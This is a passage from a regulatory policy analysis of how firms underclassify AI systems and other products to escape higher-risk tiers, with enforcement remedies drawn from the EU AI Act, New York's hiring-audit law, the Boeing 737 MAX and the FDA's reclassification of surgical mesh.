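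Software is harder to add up than dollars, because two harmless programs can make a dangerous one and two risky programs may be unrelated. The Commission's question about joint influence on a decision is therefore a better test than counting modules, though it is also easier to dispute.

The parts may also come from different companies. If an employer buys a text extractor, a general language model and a scheduling tool from three sellers and connects them to select applicants, it may have created a hiring system that none of the sellers intended. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer could have to meet them. Someone would then be legally responsible, but the employer may know little about how the language model works and may not realise that it has become a provider.

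### Staying just under a numeric line

Numeric thresholds encourage a different response, stopping just short of the number. Economists call the resulting cluster of cases "bunching" and have measured it in several fields. In France, many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a large cluster of firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50.

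The cluster does not show whether firms stopped hiring or misreported their numbers. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared official records in 2022 and concluded that many firms seemed to be under-reporting their workforce. The distinction matters for AI because a developer that trains a model with slightly less compute than California's threshold is correctly outside the tier, while one that leaves part of the training out of its total has underclassified the model.

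It is unclear whether AI developers bunch their models just below compute thresholds. Bunching would produce more models than expected just under a threshold and fewer just above it, but developers seldom publish compute figures precise enough to reveal either pattern. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fell well below California's threshold, so they are not evidence of bunching.

Bunching is also hard to detect when few models are near the threshold. If each model within 20% of the threshold were equally likely to land on either side, four out of four would fall below it by chance about one time in 16. With 14 models, the probability of 12 or more falling below it would be under 1%. A regulator that wants to detect bunching should therefore collect compute figures for models well below the threshold, because a register of models above it cannot show a surplus just below it.

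Bunching is less attractive in the EU because the Commission can designate models, so it may still place a model in the higher tier if the developer trims its compute to 9.9 × 10^24 operations. In California, trimming compute to just below 10^26 operations would keep a model out of the higher tier.

### Telling strategy from honest doubt

Some penalties depend on intent. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can require a provider to correct a wrong classification, whatever the reason. The Commission's draft describes a further power to penalise a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the high-risk rules. Colorado similarly withdraws its 60-day grace period from companies that knowingly violate the law.

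Whoop's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether underclassification is deliberate. The company sold an uncleared product after the FDA had repeatedly told it that it needed authorisation, which looks like defiance. But it also met the agency twice, explained its reasoning in a letter and defended a reading of the law that the FDA largely adopted within six months. Such open disagreement suggests honest doubt rather than an attempt to hide the device, although Whoop had an obvious commercial interest in that reading.

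Stronger evidence of deliberate underclassification would be a conflict between what a company tells the regulator and what it tells customers. The product's design can also suggest intent, for instance if a supposedly clerical CV tool includes a costly module for predicting job performance. Timing can too, if the company changes the stated purpose shortly before launch but leaves the product the same.

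One such sign is rarely enough to show that a product was deliberately underclassified. For example, if 10% of underclassified products are deliberate cases, and conflicting descriptions turn up in 60% of the deliberate cases and 10% of the honest ones, a product with conflicting descriptions has only a 40% chance of being a deliberate case. If a second, independent sign is equally informative, a product with both signs has an 80% chance.

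Written reasons make intent easier to establish later. The Commission's draft asks a provider that claims the exemption to record four things:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system matches a listed high-risk use
- which exemption condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people

A provider that wrote "does not evaluate applicants" and then sold a tool that ranks them would struggle to call this a misunderstanding. But a provider that denies having a listed use never has to write this record. Asking for a short statement from any provider whose system works in a listed area, such as employment, would close that gap with little extra work.

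Legislators should also be careful about how much knowledge a penalty requires. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting his cash transactions was illegal, not just that he did it to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement the same year. A rule for AI could likewise penalise a provider that knowingly misdescribed its system, without requiring proof that the provider knew what Article 6 says.

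### Judging by foreseeable use

If companies manipulate a product's stated purpose to get a lower tier, a regulator can classify the product by its foreseeable uses instead. Companies then gain less from changing the wording, and the classification better reflects the harm, since a label saying "not for recruitment" doesn't help an applicant whom the tool has rejected.

Makers of general tools are likely to object that foreseeable use is too broad a test. Anyone can foresee that some employers will paste CVs into a chatbot, some teachers will ask it to mark essays and some bank clerks will ask it about loans, and each of these is close to a use on the EU's high-risk list. If that were enough to make a tool high-risk, the tier would include nearly every general assistant and many translation and search tools, and it would no longer separate dangerous products from ordinary ones. Small providers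 would have to comply with rules for uses they had never sought.

That would be a strong objection to a pure foreseeability test, but the Commission's draft does not go that far. The Act distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a provider can stay out of the high-risk tier by clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses. The danger is that classification could again depend only on wording, because every provider could add the same paragraph to every document without changing the product.

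Actual use is a better guide where the provider can see it. The FDA cited people who monitored their hypertension with Whoop's feature, and a company that hosts an AI system often has similar evidence in its support requests and customer accounts. A rule could accept a provider's exclusion at launch but stop accepting it if the provider learns that many customers ignore it and does nothing effective to stop them. The rule should consider the number of these customers as well as their percentage, since 1% of a tool's 200,000 business customers using it for hiring would be 2,000 employers. It would also need a safeguard, such as a duty to review customer use once a year, because otherwise providers would have a reason not to look.

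### Replacing one steep step with several small ones

Another remedy is to spread requirements over several levels, so that a company that stays just below a boundary avoids only part of the burden. Canada's questionnaire already sorts systems into four levels, and the EU's chemical rules require more data at each higher tonnage threshold.

How much this helps depends on what manipulation costs. Suppose 1,000 products are spread evenly over a risk score from 0 to 100, the full set of duties costs €250,000 and any company can shave two points off its score. Compare a single boundary with five boundaries that each add €50,000 of duties:

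| | One boundary | Five boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Products within two points above a boundary | 20 | 100 |
| Duties each can avoid | €250,000 | €50,000 |
| Duties avoided if manipulation is free | €5 million | €5 million |
| Duties avoided if manipulation costs €80,000 | €5 million | None |

If companies can lower their scores for free, smaller steps between tiers don't reduce the total oversight they avoid. With steps a fifth the size, five times as many companies each avoid a fifth as much. Smaller steps work only when lowering the score costs a company more than dropping a step would save it. They would do little about wording, because rewriting a brochure costs almost nothing, but should do more about compute or product design, where a lower score requires real changes.

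Bunching can persist in a stepped system, as it did under Japan's fuel economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars in steps by weight. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) found that cars clustered just above the weights where the targets eased, and estimated that carmakers had added weight to about 10% of models. Adding a little weight was evidently cheaper for them than improving fuel economy.

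More tiers also mean more disputes about which tier a product belongs in, and more honest mistakes. For AI, a single intermediate tier would probably provide most of the benefit. Providers just below the high tier could be required to register their systems and keep test records. This is so little work that few would bother to avoid it, and it would give inspectors records to start from.

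## Finding misclassified and unclassified systems

Misclassified systems are easiest to find when somebody has recorded them as low-risk, because the record names a product and a company. Systems that appear in no record are harder to find and probably more numerous. The EU AI Act has a register for the first group but provides very little for finding the second.

### The register of exempted systems

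A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption accepts that its system has a listed high-risk use but argues that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must document this argument and give it to the authorities on request (Article 6(4)), and must register itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)). The database will probably have few entries before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

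In November 2025 the European Commission tried to abolish the registration duty. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the duty as a burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. The Commission expected abolition to save €148,500 a year, about 0.05% of the lowest estimate of savings from the whole package of amendments. It started with about 222,750 EU companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10% of those developers have a system with a high-risk use, and that at most 20% of that group could claim the exemption. This left 1,485 companies, each of which would spend 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour.

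In a joint opinion of January 2026, two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, called the savings negligible and warned that providers would have an "undesirable incentive" to claim the exemption without critical analysis. Registration also lets authorities learn that a system exists before it goes on sale, and lets customers check it before they buy. A duty to keep a file for inspectors provides neither benefit, since inspectors must know about a system before they can ask for its file.

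The objection largely succeeded. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) reported that negotiators had reinstated registration, and the law firm Lewis Silkin confirms that the duty survived in the final text. In that text, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the entry. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, a provider must still enter:

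- its name and contact details
- the system's trade name and intended purpose
- the exemption condition it relies on
- whether the system is still on the market

The amendments deleted a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The summary was the more useful of the two. For example, the provider of the CV tool that highlights welding certificates could describe its purpose as "helps recruiters review applications" and claim that it only prepares for an assessment. A rival or job applicant who read that entry could not tell whether the tool also reorders the list. Even if writing the summary took half of the 2.5 hours, deleting it saved the EU's companies only about €74,000 a year.

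Entries for police, migration and border control systems contain even less information. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, they go into a non-public section and omit the exemption condition. The public cannot check them, and the officials who can see them have to ask the provider which condition it claims.

### Reclassification under Article 80

An authority that doubts an exemption can follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80*:

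1. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk, it evaluates the system against the exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline.
3. If customers use the system in other EU countries, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
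4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market.

The provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. Article 80 sets no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. This is fair to providers that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a provider with a weak case for the exemption claim it and wait to see whether the authority questions the claim.

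The procedure covers only systems whose providers claimed the exemption. If a provider denies that its system has a listed use, or has never considered the question, the authority must use other powers. Article 83, for example, lets it act against a high-risk system that lacks a required registration or conformity marking. The authority must first find the system and show that it is high-risk, without a file in which the provider accepts that the system has a listed use.

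Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects such a system is misclassified must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

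### Comparing classifications of similar products

Chemical regulators can also find doubtful classifications by comparing what different companies report about the same substance. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, publishes an inventory of the classifications that companies report to it. It had received more than three million notifications by the first deadline, in January 2011. ECHA does not verify them, so the inventory can show several conflicting classifications for one substance, with the number of companies that reported each.

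Suppose 240 suppliers put a solvent in Category 3 for acute toxicity and 60 put it in Category 4. An inspector can see without any testing that at least one group seems to be wrong. However, the majority may have copied one another, while one of the 60 may have paid for a better study. Two suppliers who disagree can also both be right if their versions of the substance contain different impurities.

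EU law has long required companies that disagree on a classification to make every effort to agree, but many conflicting entries remained. A 2024 amendment therefore requires a company to give its reasons for diverging from the inventory's most severe classification for a hazard class. Inspectors can check these reasons. For example, a laboratory can test a company's claim that its product lacks a particular impurity.

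The method would need adapting for AI, since two companies rarely sell the same system, though they often sell similar ones. If 18 of 20 providers of CV-ranking tools register them as high-risk and two claim the exemption, those two are obvious candidates for an evaluation. To make this comparison easy, the register would need standard categories of intended purpose as well as each provider's own description. Regulators could then ask any provider that chose a lower tier than most of its category to explain why. The comparison would fail where a whole industry makes the same mistake, or where the providers that misclassified their systems never registered them.

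### New York City's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that a regulator can learn little from an absence of records. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year. According to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7.

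For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices. In early 2024, the investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers don't prove mass disobedience, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score, so it largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The students had no way to know how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 40% did, about 156 should have posted an audit and only 12% of those did. If 5% did, about 20 should have posted one and nearly all did.

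*New York City AI Law*, from the human resources association SHRM, reports that the law's scope changed late in drafting. It quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who calls the law "absolutely toothless" because of the discretion it leaves to employers.

According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city agency that enforces the law examined 32 companies and flagged one compliance problem. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies in 2025 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real, the agency detected about 6% of the problems at companies it had examined. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but that would not easily explain so large a gap. The agency has since promised more proactive enforcement.

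Such a law would be much easier to enforce if every employer above a certain size had to state on its careers page that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses one and has had it audited, or that it uses one outside the law's scope, with a reason. This would take a few minutes a year. A missing statement would itself be a violation, and an inspector could detect a false one by checking the company's software contracts.

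### Gaps in government inventories

Even governments' inventories of their own AI systems can be incomplete. US federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since a 2020 executive order. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of those 20 inventories contained gaps or errors.

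Some entries in agencies' AI inventories did not belong there. In 2024, the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI. The department had no procedure for checking whether its staff had described systems correctly. The inventories were still useful, because auditors could not have found these errors without a written record. By December 2024, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses, but some of the increase may reflect better counting rather than added AI.

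A regulator can estimate how many systems a register is missing by comparing it with a second, independent list. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and later see what share of a new catch has marks. The formula is:

total ≈ (systems in the register × systems in the second list) / systems in both

Suppose a register contains 400 hiring tools. Researchers search job advertisements and purchasing records and find 150 tools, 60 of which are in the register. The estimated total is 400 × 150 / 60, or 1,000, so about 600 tools are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because well-known products are more likely to appear in both lists. But it would give a regulator a rough figure that it could not otherwise get, and inspectors could start with the 90 unregistered tools that the researchers found.

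### Systems sold before the rules start

Many high-risk systems will lawfully stay out of the EU register. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties and moved this cut-off to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

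The amendments also clarify that the date that counts is when the provider sold the first unit of a type and model. If a company sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies of the same design for years without meeting the high-risk duties, although the bans on certain practices still apply.

An inspector who finds an unregistered CV-ranking tool in 2029 must establish when the first copy went on sale and whether the design has changed significantly since. This is hard because software changes often and the provider holds the records of those changes. A provider can also make only a series of small updates, none of which looks significant alone.

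The exempt group could shrink slowly. If 15% of these systems underwent a significant change or left the market each year, 61% would still be exempt after three years and 44% after five. There are good reasons to exempt old products from new rules, such as the cost of redesigning something customers already rely on, but the law could still have required providers to register old systems and keep a copy of the version on sale at the cut-off date. An inspector could then compare that copy with the current version, at almost no cost to the provider.

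### When a fine deters underclassification

Detection matters partly because companies take it into account. The simplest model compares what a company saves by avoiding the high-risk duties with the fine it can expect. Avoiding them pays if:

d × F < S

where d is the probability of detection, F is the fine and S is the cost of compliance. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the Commission, estimated compliance costs of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees. A fine of €500,000 would then deter the firm only if the probability of detection exceeded 43% to 64%.

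Small firms face much lower fines. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. The table applies the same compliance costs to firms of different sizes, although larger firms would probably pay more:

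| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | Impossible |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 72% to over 100% |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | 14–21% |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million | 5–7% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | about 1% |

For the firm with a turnover of €5 million, and for any other small firm with a turnover below €7.2 million, the maximum fine is less than the saving even if detection is certain. Authorities can consider the financial benefit of a breach when they set a fine, but they cannot exceed the maximum. The change for small mid-caps was also large, since a company with a turnover of €150 million previously faced a maximum of €15 million.

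The model leaves out a significant cost. A firm that gets caught must also comply late or withdraw the product, and it may lose sales while it does so. If W is the profit it loses, compliance is the cheaper choice when:

d > S / (F + S + W)

For the firm with a turnover of €5 million and a fine of €150,000, the results are:

| Consequences of detection | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|
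| Fine only | Impossible |
| Fine and late compliance | 59–68% |
| Fine, late compliance and €200,000 of lost profit | 38–48% |
| Fine, late compliance and €1 million of lost profit | 16–22% |

The threat of withdrawal can therefore deter a small firm more than the fine does, especially if the firm has only one product. But the threat is weak where the authority lets the provider keep selling while it corrects the mistake. A provider that makes a plausible claim to the exemption, and corrects it when told to, may pay no fine and lose no sales. Its expected cost is then d × S, which is lower than S unless detection is certain, so on purely financial grounds it should wait.

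Real detection rates are probably below most of these thresholds. The New York figures suggest about 6%, though for a different kind of law. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gives a more careful estimate, based on companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had reason to look harder, and the number of frauds that came to light implied that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. A small AI provider is likely to attract less attention than a large listed company, which has auditors and investors watching it.

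All of these results depend on the cost of compliance, which is disputed. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated it at about €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures, plus up to €7,500 for verification in some cases. If compliance costs €10,000, even a €150,000 fine would deter violations at any detection rate above 7%. Making compliance cheaper therefore also deters violations, and the simplified documents that the 2026 amendments allow for smaller companies may help more than a higher fine would.

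Where compliance is expensive, legislators could raise the maximum fine for deliberate misclassification so that the fine always exceeds what the company saved. Such a fine could bankrupt a small firm. That is a good reason to spare firms that made honest mistakes, but it would be odd to guarantee that a firm can profit from misclassifying a system deliberately.

The penalty for failing to register an exempted system seems to depend on each country's law, because the list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum does not include Article 6(4) or Article 49(2). For systems supervised by the AI Office, however, the amended Act allows fines for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. A provider that fails to register could therefore face very different penalties depending on who supervises it.

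### A random audit of exempted systems

Inspectors usually examine the cases that look suspicious. This finds more errors per visit than choosing at random, but it cannot show how common errors are. To measure that, an authority has to draw a random sample from the register. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of sampled systems with the wrong tier and n is the number sampled. If 15% of exempted systems turned out to be high-risk, the margins would be:

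| Systems audited | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 |
| 100 | ±7.0 |
| 200 | ±4.9 |
| 400 | ±3.5 |

Suppose authorities audit 200 systems and find that 30 are high-risk. The error rate in the sample is 15%, and the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. If the register holds 1,485 systems, one for each company in the Commission's estimate, about 150 to 300 of them are wrongly exempt. At three days of expert time per system, auditing the 200 systems would take about 2.7 full-time people a year.

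The EU's 27 countries should do this audit together. An average country would have about 55 of the 1,485 systems, too few to detect anything but a large change from year to year. A joint audit could also show whether national authorities interpret the exemption in the same way.

Selecting a system at random does not give an authority "sufficient reason" to start an Article 80 evaluation. But Article 80 also allows appropriate checks that use the database, and an authority can request a provider's written assessment under Article 6(4). An audit could begin with these requests and move to a full evaluation only where the documents raise doubts. Reviewers would also have to test some systems with convincing documents, or they would miss providers whose well-written documents describe their products inaccurately.

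Random audits also deter misclassification. Auditing 200 of 1,485 systems each year gives every provider a 13% chance of selection in one year and 35% over three. On its own, the three-year chance is just below the 38% chance of detection that would deter the small firm if detection cost it €200,000 in profit. This comparison assumes that every audit of a misclassified system finds the error.

An audit of the register does not cover unregistered systems, which may be the larger problem. On the Commission's assumptions, about 5,900 companies have high-risk systems that do not qualify for the exemption. If only a tenth of them never assessed their systems, that would be 590 companies, about twice the upper estimate of the number of wrongly exempt systems.

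### Complaints, incident reports and whistleblowers

Outsiders can point inspectors to unregistered systems. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office can investigate complaints about the systems it supervises. But the people harmed by a system may not know about it. Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but a deployer that thinks its system is low-risk will probably not do so.

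The Comptroller's auditors found that New York City had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and that three-quarters of their test calls to the city's helpline failed to reach the right agency. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Rival companies may be a better source of complaints because they know the market and lose sales to competitors that avoid the cost of compliance, but they also have a motive to exaggerate.

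Incident reports also tend to miss misclassified systems, because the AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Authorities can partly make up for this by using other sources, such as discrimination claims, data protection cases and accident investigations. A labour court that hears three claims about the same recruitment software may have found a misclassified system without knowing it. The court or the equality body involved would need a simple way to tell the AI regulator, which could then check the register for the product.

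Employees usually have the best information about misclassification because they may have seen the sales plan, the test results or an email suggesting that the product be called an assistant. EU law protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened a secure channel for such reports in November 2025.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders can contribute a good deal to detection. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Money made a large difference, with employees revealing 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other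 industries.

The AI Act offers no such reward. A reward would probably bring in more reports, including false ones from people with a grudge, and inspectors would have to spend time on each. Rewards paid only from collected fines would limit that problem, but a share of a €150,000 fine may not persuade anyone at a small company to risk their job. Customers may be a more realistic source of information about small providers. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool can see that it scores people. The Act could require the employer to check the tool's register entry before using it and to report an entry that does not match what the tool does.

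## Moving a product to another tier

A correct classification can go out of date when the maker alters the product, customers find a new use for it, or researchers learn something new about it even though it hasn't changed. Different people notice each of these first, and some have no reason to report it.

| What changes | Who can notice first | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time in the main example |
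|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product | The maker | The maker, unless the rule requires it to consult the regulator | Tests of the new version | Boeing 737 MAX: about three years from the change to the grounding |
| Its use | The customer | The law, as soon as the purpose changes | The new purpose | EU AI Act: no example yet |
| Knowledge about it | Doctors, researchers or the regulator | The regulator | Published studies and injury reports | Prolapse mesh: over four years from expert advice to a new class |

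### A changed product: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers must rate the ways each system could fail, though aviation regulators do not put whole airliners into risk tiers. The ratings run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and a worse rating requires more analysis. An outdated rating works like underclassification because the system escapes checks meant for it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

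Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". A "hazardous" rating would have required two further analyses, one of what happens when each part fails and one of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident. Either might have exposed the main weakness of MCAS, its reliance on a single sensor. Boeing considered a 2.5-degree activation but tested only the 0.6-degree one in the simulator. Its engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would correct each in turn.

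The old test was no longer enough once the limit on MCAS was raised. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities. Under the old limit, the stabiliser would stop after about two seconds, before the pilot had to do anything. Under the new limit, it would have moved 1.1 degrees by the time the pilot responded, and could continue for another five seconds. A degree of tilt has less effect at low speed, so the danger did not grow in proportion to the angle, but the new limit still needed to be tested.

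In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing, based on FAA guidance, had assumed they would when it assessed the hazard.

Indonesian investigators found that the higher limit moved the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment specified (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). The international team also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed.

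The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had filed no documents describing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA had also handed much of the work to Boeing. It first kept the approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on its behalf and were overseen by an FAA office of 45 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

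The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Under that process, the maker of a modified aircraft must reassess only the parts that a change affects, and the FAA relies on the maker to identify which changes are significant. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the watchdog as saying that because Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, the FAA "did not focus on the system". The watchdog still lists its recommendation to update the rule on modified aircraft as open.

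A rule for AI could avoid the word "significant" by tying each classification to the facts it depends on. In Boeing's case, these would have included a limit of 0.6 degrees and a range of speeds. Exceeding either would have reopened the rating, even if nobody thought the change was important. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a text extractor could record that the tool gives no scores and does not reorder applicants, and would have to reassess it before releasing a version that does either. This works only for facts that were recorded, and the international team found that the aviation process was weakest on cumulative effects and interactions between systems. A provider should also periodically compare the whole product with the version it originally assessed.

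### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already uses a version of this idea for medical AI. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the maker's planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

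For example, a plan for software that looks for eye disease might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new cameras, provided the new version still detects 85% of cases in a fixed test. Adding a second disease would fall outside the plan and need a new review. The maker still has to notice when a change falls outside the plan, but the FDA has already decided what the plan covers and what evidence each version needs, so a change within the plan takes only as long as its tests.

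The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change to such a system does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider set it out in the original one.

Under these plans, the regulator does not check each update, so it depends on the maker to run the tests honestly. Without the fixed test, small losses could accumulate from version to version, as they can along a chain of predicates. The plans help least with low-tier products that no regulator reviewed in the first place, where reclassification is most likely to be missed.

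### A changed use: the customer becomes the provider

A change of purpose can move a product to another tier even if the software stays the same. Suppose a firm buys a general writing assistant, which is not high-risk, and sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet the provider's duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, as well as its duties as a user. A firm also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

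The move takes legal effect immediately, without a decision from any authority, and the only evidence needed is the new purpose. In practice it may take years, because the firm is the first to know about the new use and may never have heard of Article 25. The article also sets no minimum scale, so it is unclear whether a manager who once pastes 80 CVs into a chatbot has changed the chatbot's purpose. No case can settle this until the high-risk duties apply.

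A customer usually lacks the information that a provider needs. The European Union's July 2026 amendments therefore spell out what the original provider must hand over:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- access for testing and validation

Failure to cooperate can now bring the same maximum fine as a breach of the high-risk duties. But the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most sellers of general tools will presumably include this restriction. The exemption is fair to a company that did not want its system used this way, since it would otherwise have to support uses it had forbidden. It also means that firms that repurpose a tool against the provider's wishes will often know the least about it.

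The same article may provide a partial remedy, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers whose AI it uses. The amended text does not make clear how this requirement fits with the exemption. Until that is clarified, a firm that wants to repurpose a tool would be wise to get the documents before it starts, and to choose another tool if the seller refuses.

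### New knowledge: surgical mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, organs such as the bladder or womb drop and press into the vagina. Surgeons can repair the damage with the patient's own tissue or reinforce the repair with mesh inserted through the vagina. According to *FDA Increases Regulatory Requirements for Transvaginal Mesh* (Mezher, 2016), the FDA cleared the first mesh for this operation in 1992. It was in class II, so manufacturers could get later products cleared by showing that they resembled earlier ones.

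| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The FDA clears the first mesh for the operation |
| September 2011 | An expert panel advises moving the mesh to class III |
| January 2012 | The FDA starts ordering makers to study their products after sale |
| May 2014 | The FDA proposes the move |
| January 2016 | The mesh enters class III |
| April 2019 | The FDA orders the remaining makers to stop selling it |

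Patients had reported thousands of injuries by 2016, including pain and bleeding, but the law required the FDA to publish a proposal, hold a panel meeting and consider public comments before it could change the product's class. The FDA also had to base the change on publicly available "valid scientific evidence", which excluded trade secrets and the contents of a pending application for approval. A similar rule might prevent an AI regulator from using confidential test results it already held to move a company's product to a higher tier.

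The standard of proof for reclassification was fairly low. In *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), the FDA found that nobody had established the mesh's safety and effectiveness, that lighter controls were not enough and that the mesh posed a potential unreasonable risk, but it did not find that the mesh was unsafe. About 50 of the roughly 200 public comments asked for a ban, recall or suspension of all surgical mesh. The agency refused, partly because a ban requires proof of an "unreasonable and substantial" risk and a mandatory recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm. Reclassification was possible on weaker evidence because it left the makers a chance to prove that their mesh was safe and effective.

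The burden of proof then applied to every product of the type. One commenter asked the FDA to leave a kind of graft made from biological tissue out of the reclassification, and cited 18 publications. Six reported on fewer than 15 patients each, and several others concerned different operations or lacked a control group. The FDA kept the grafts in the new class because the evidence did not show that their balance of benefits and risks differed from that of the other products.

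A companion order, the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016), required makers to apply for approval but let them keep selling existing products in the meantime. By 2019 two makers remained, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, and the FDA told them it needed evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it (American Hospital Association, 2019). They had not supplied it, so the FDA ordered them to stop selling the mesh.

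Boston Scientific (2019) objected that the order would "severely limit treatment options" for women with prolapse, and pointed to its years of work with the FDA on clinical evidence. The company's own studies later gave this objection some support, since its mesh was about as safe and effective after 36 months as repair with the patient's own tissue. The FDA still did not change its view, because mesh has additional risks, such as wearing through into the vagina, and the studies showed no extra benefit to outweigh them.

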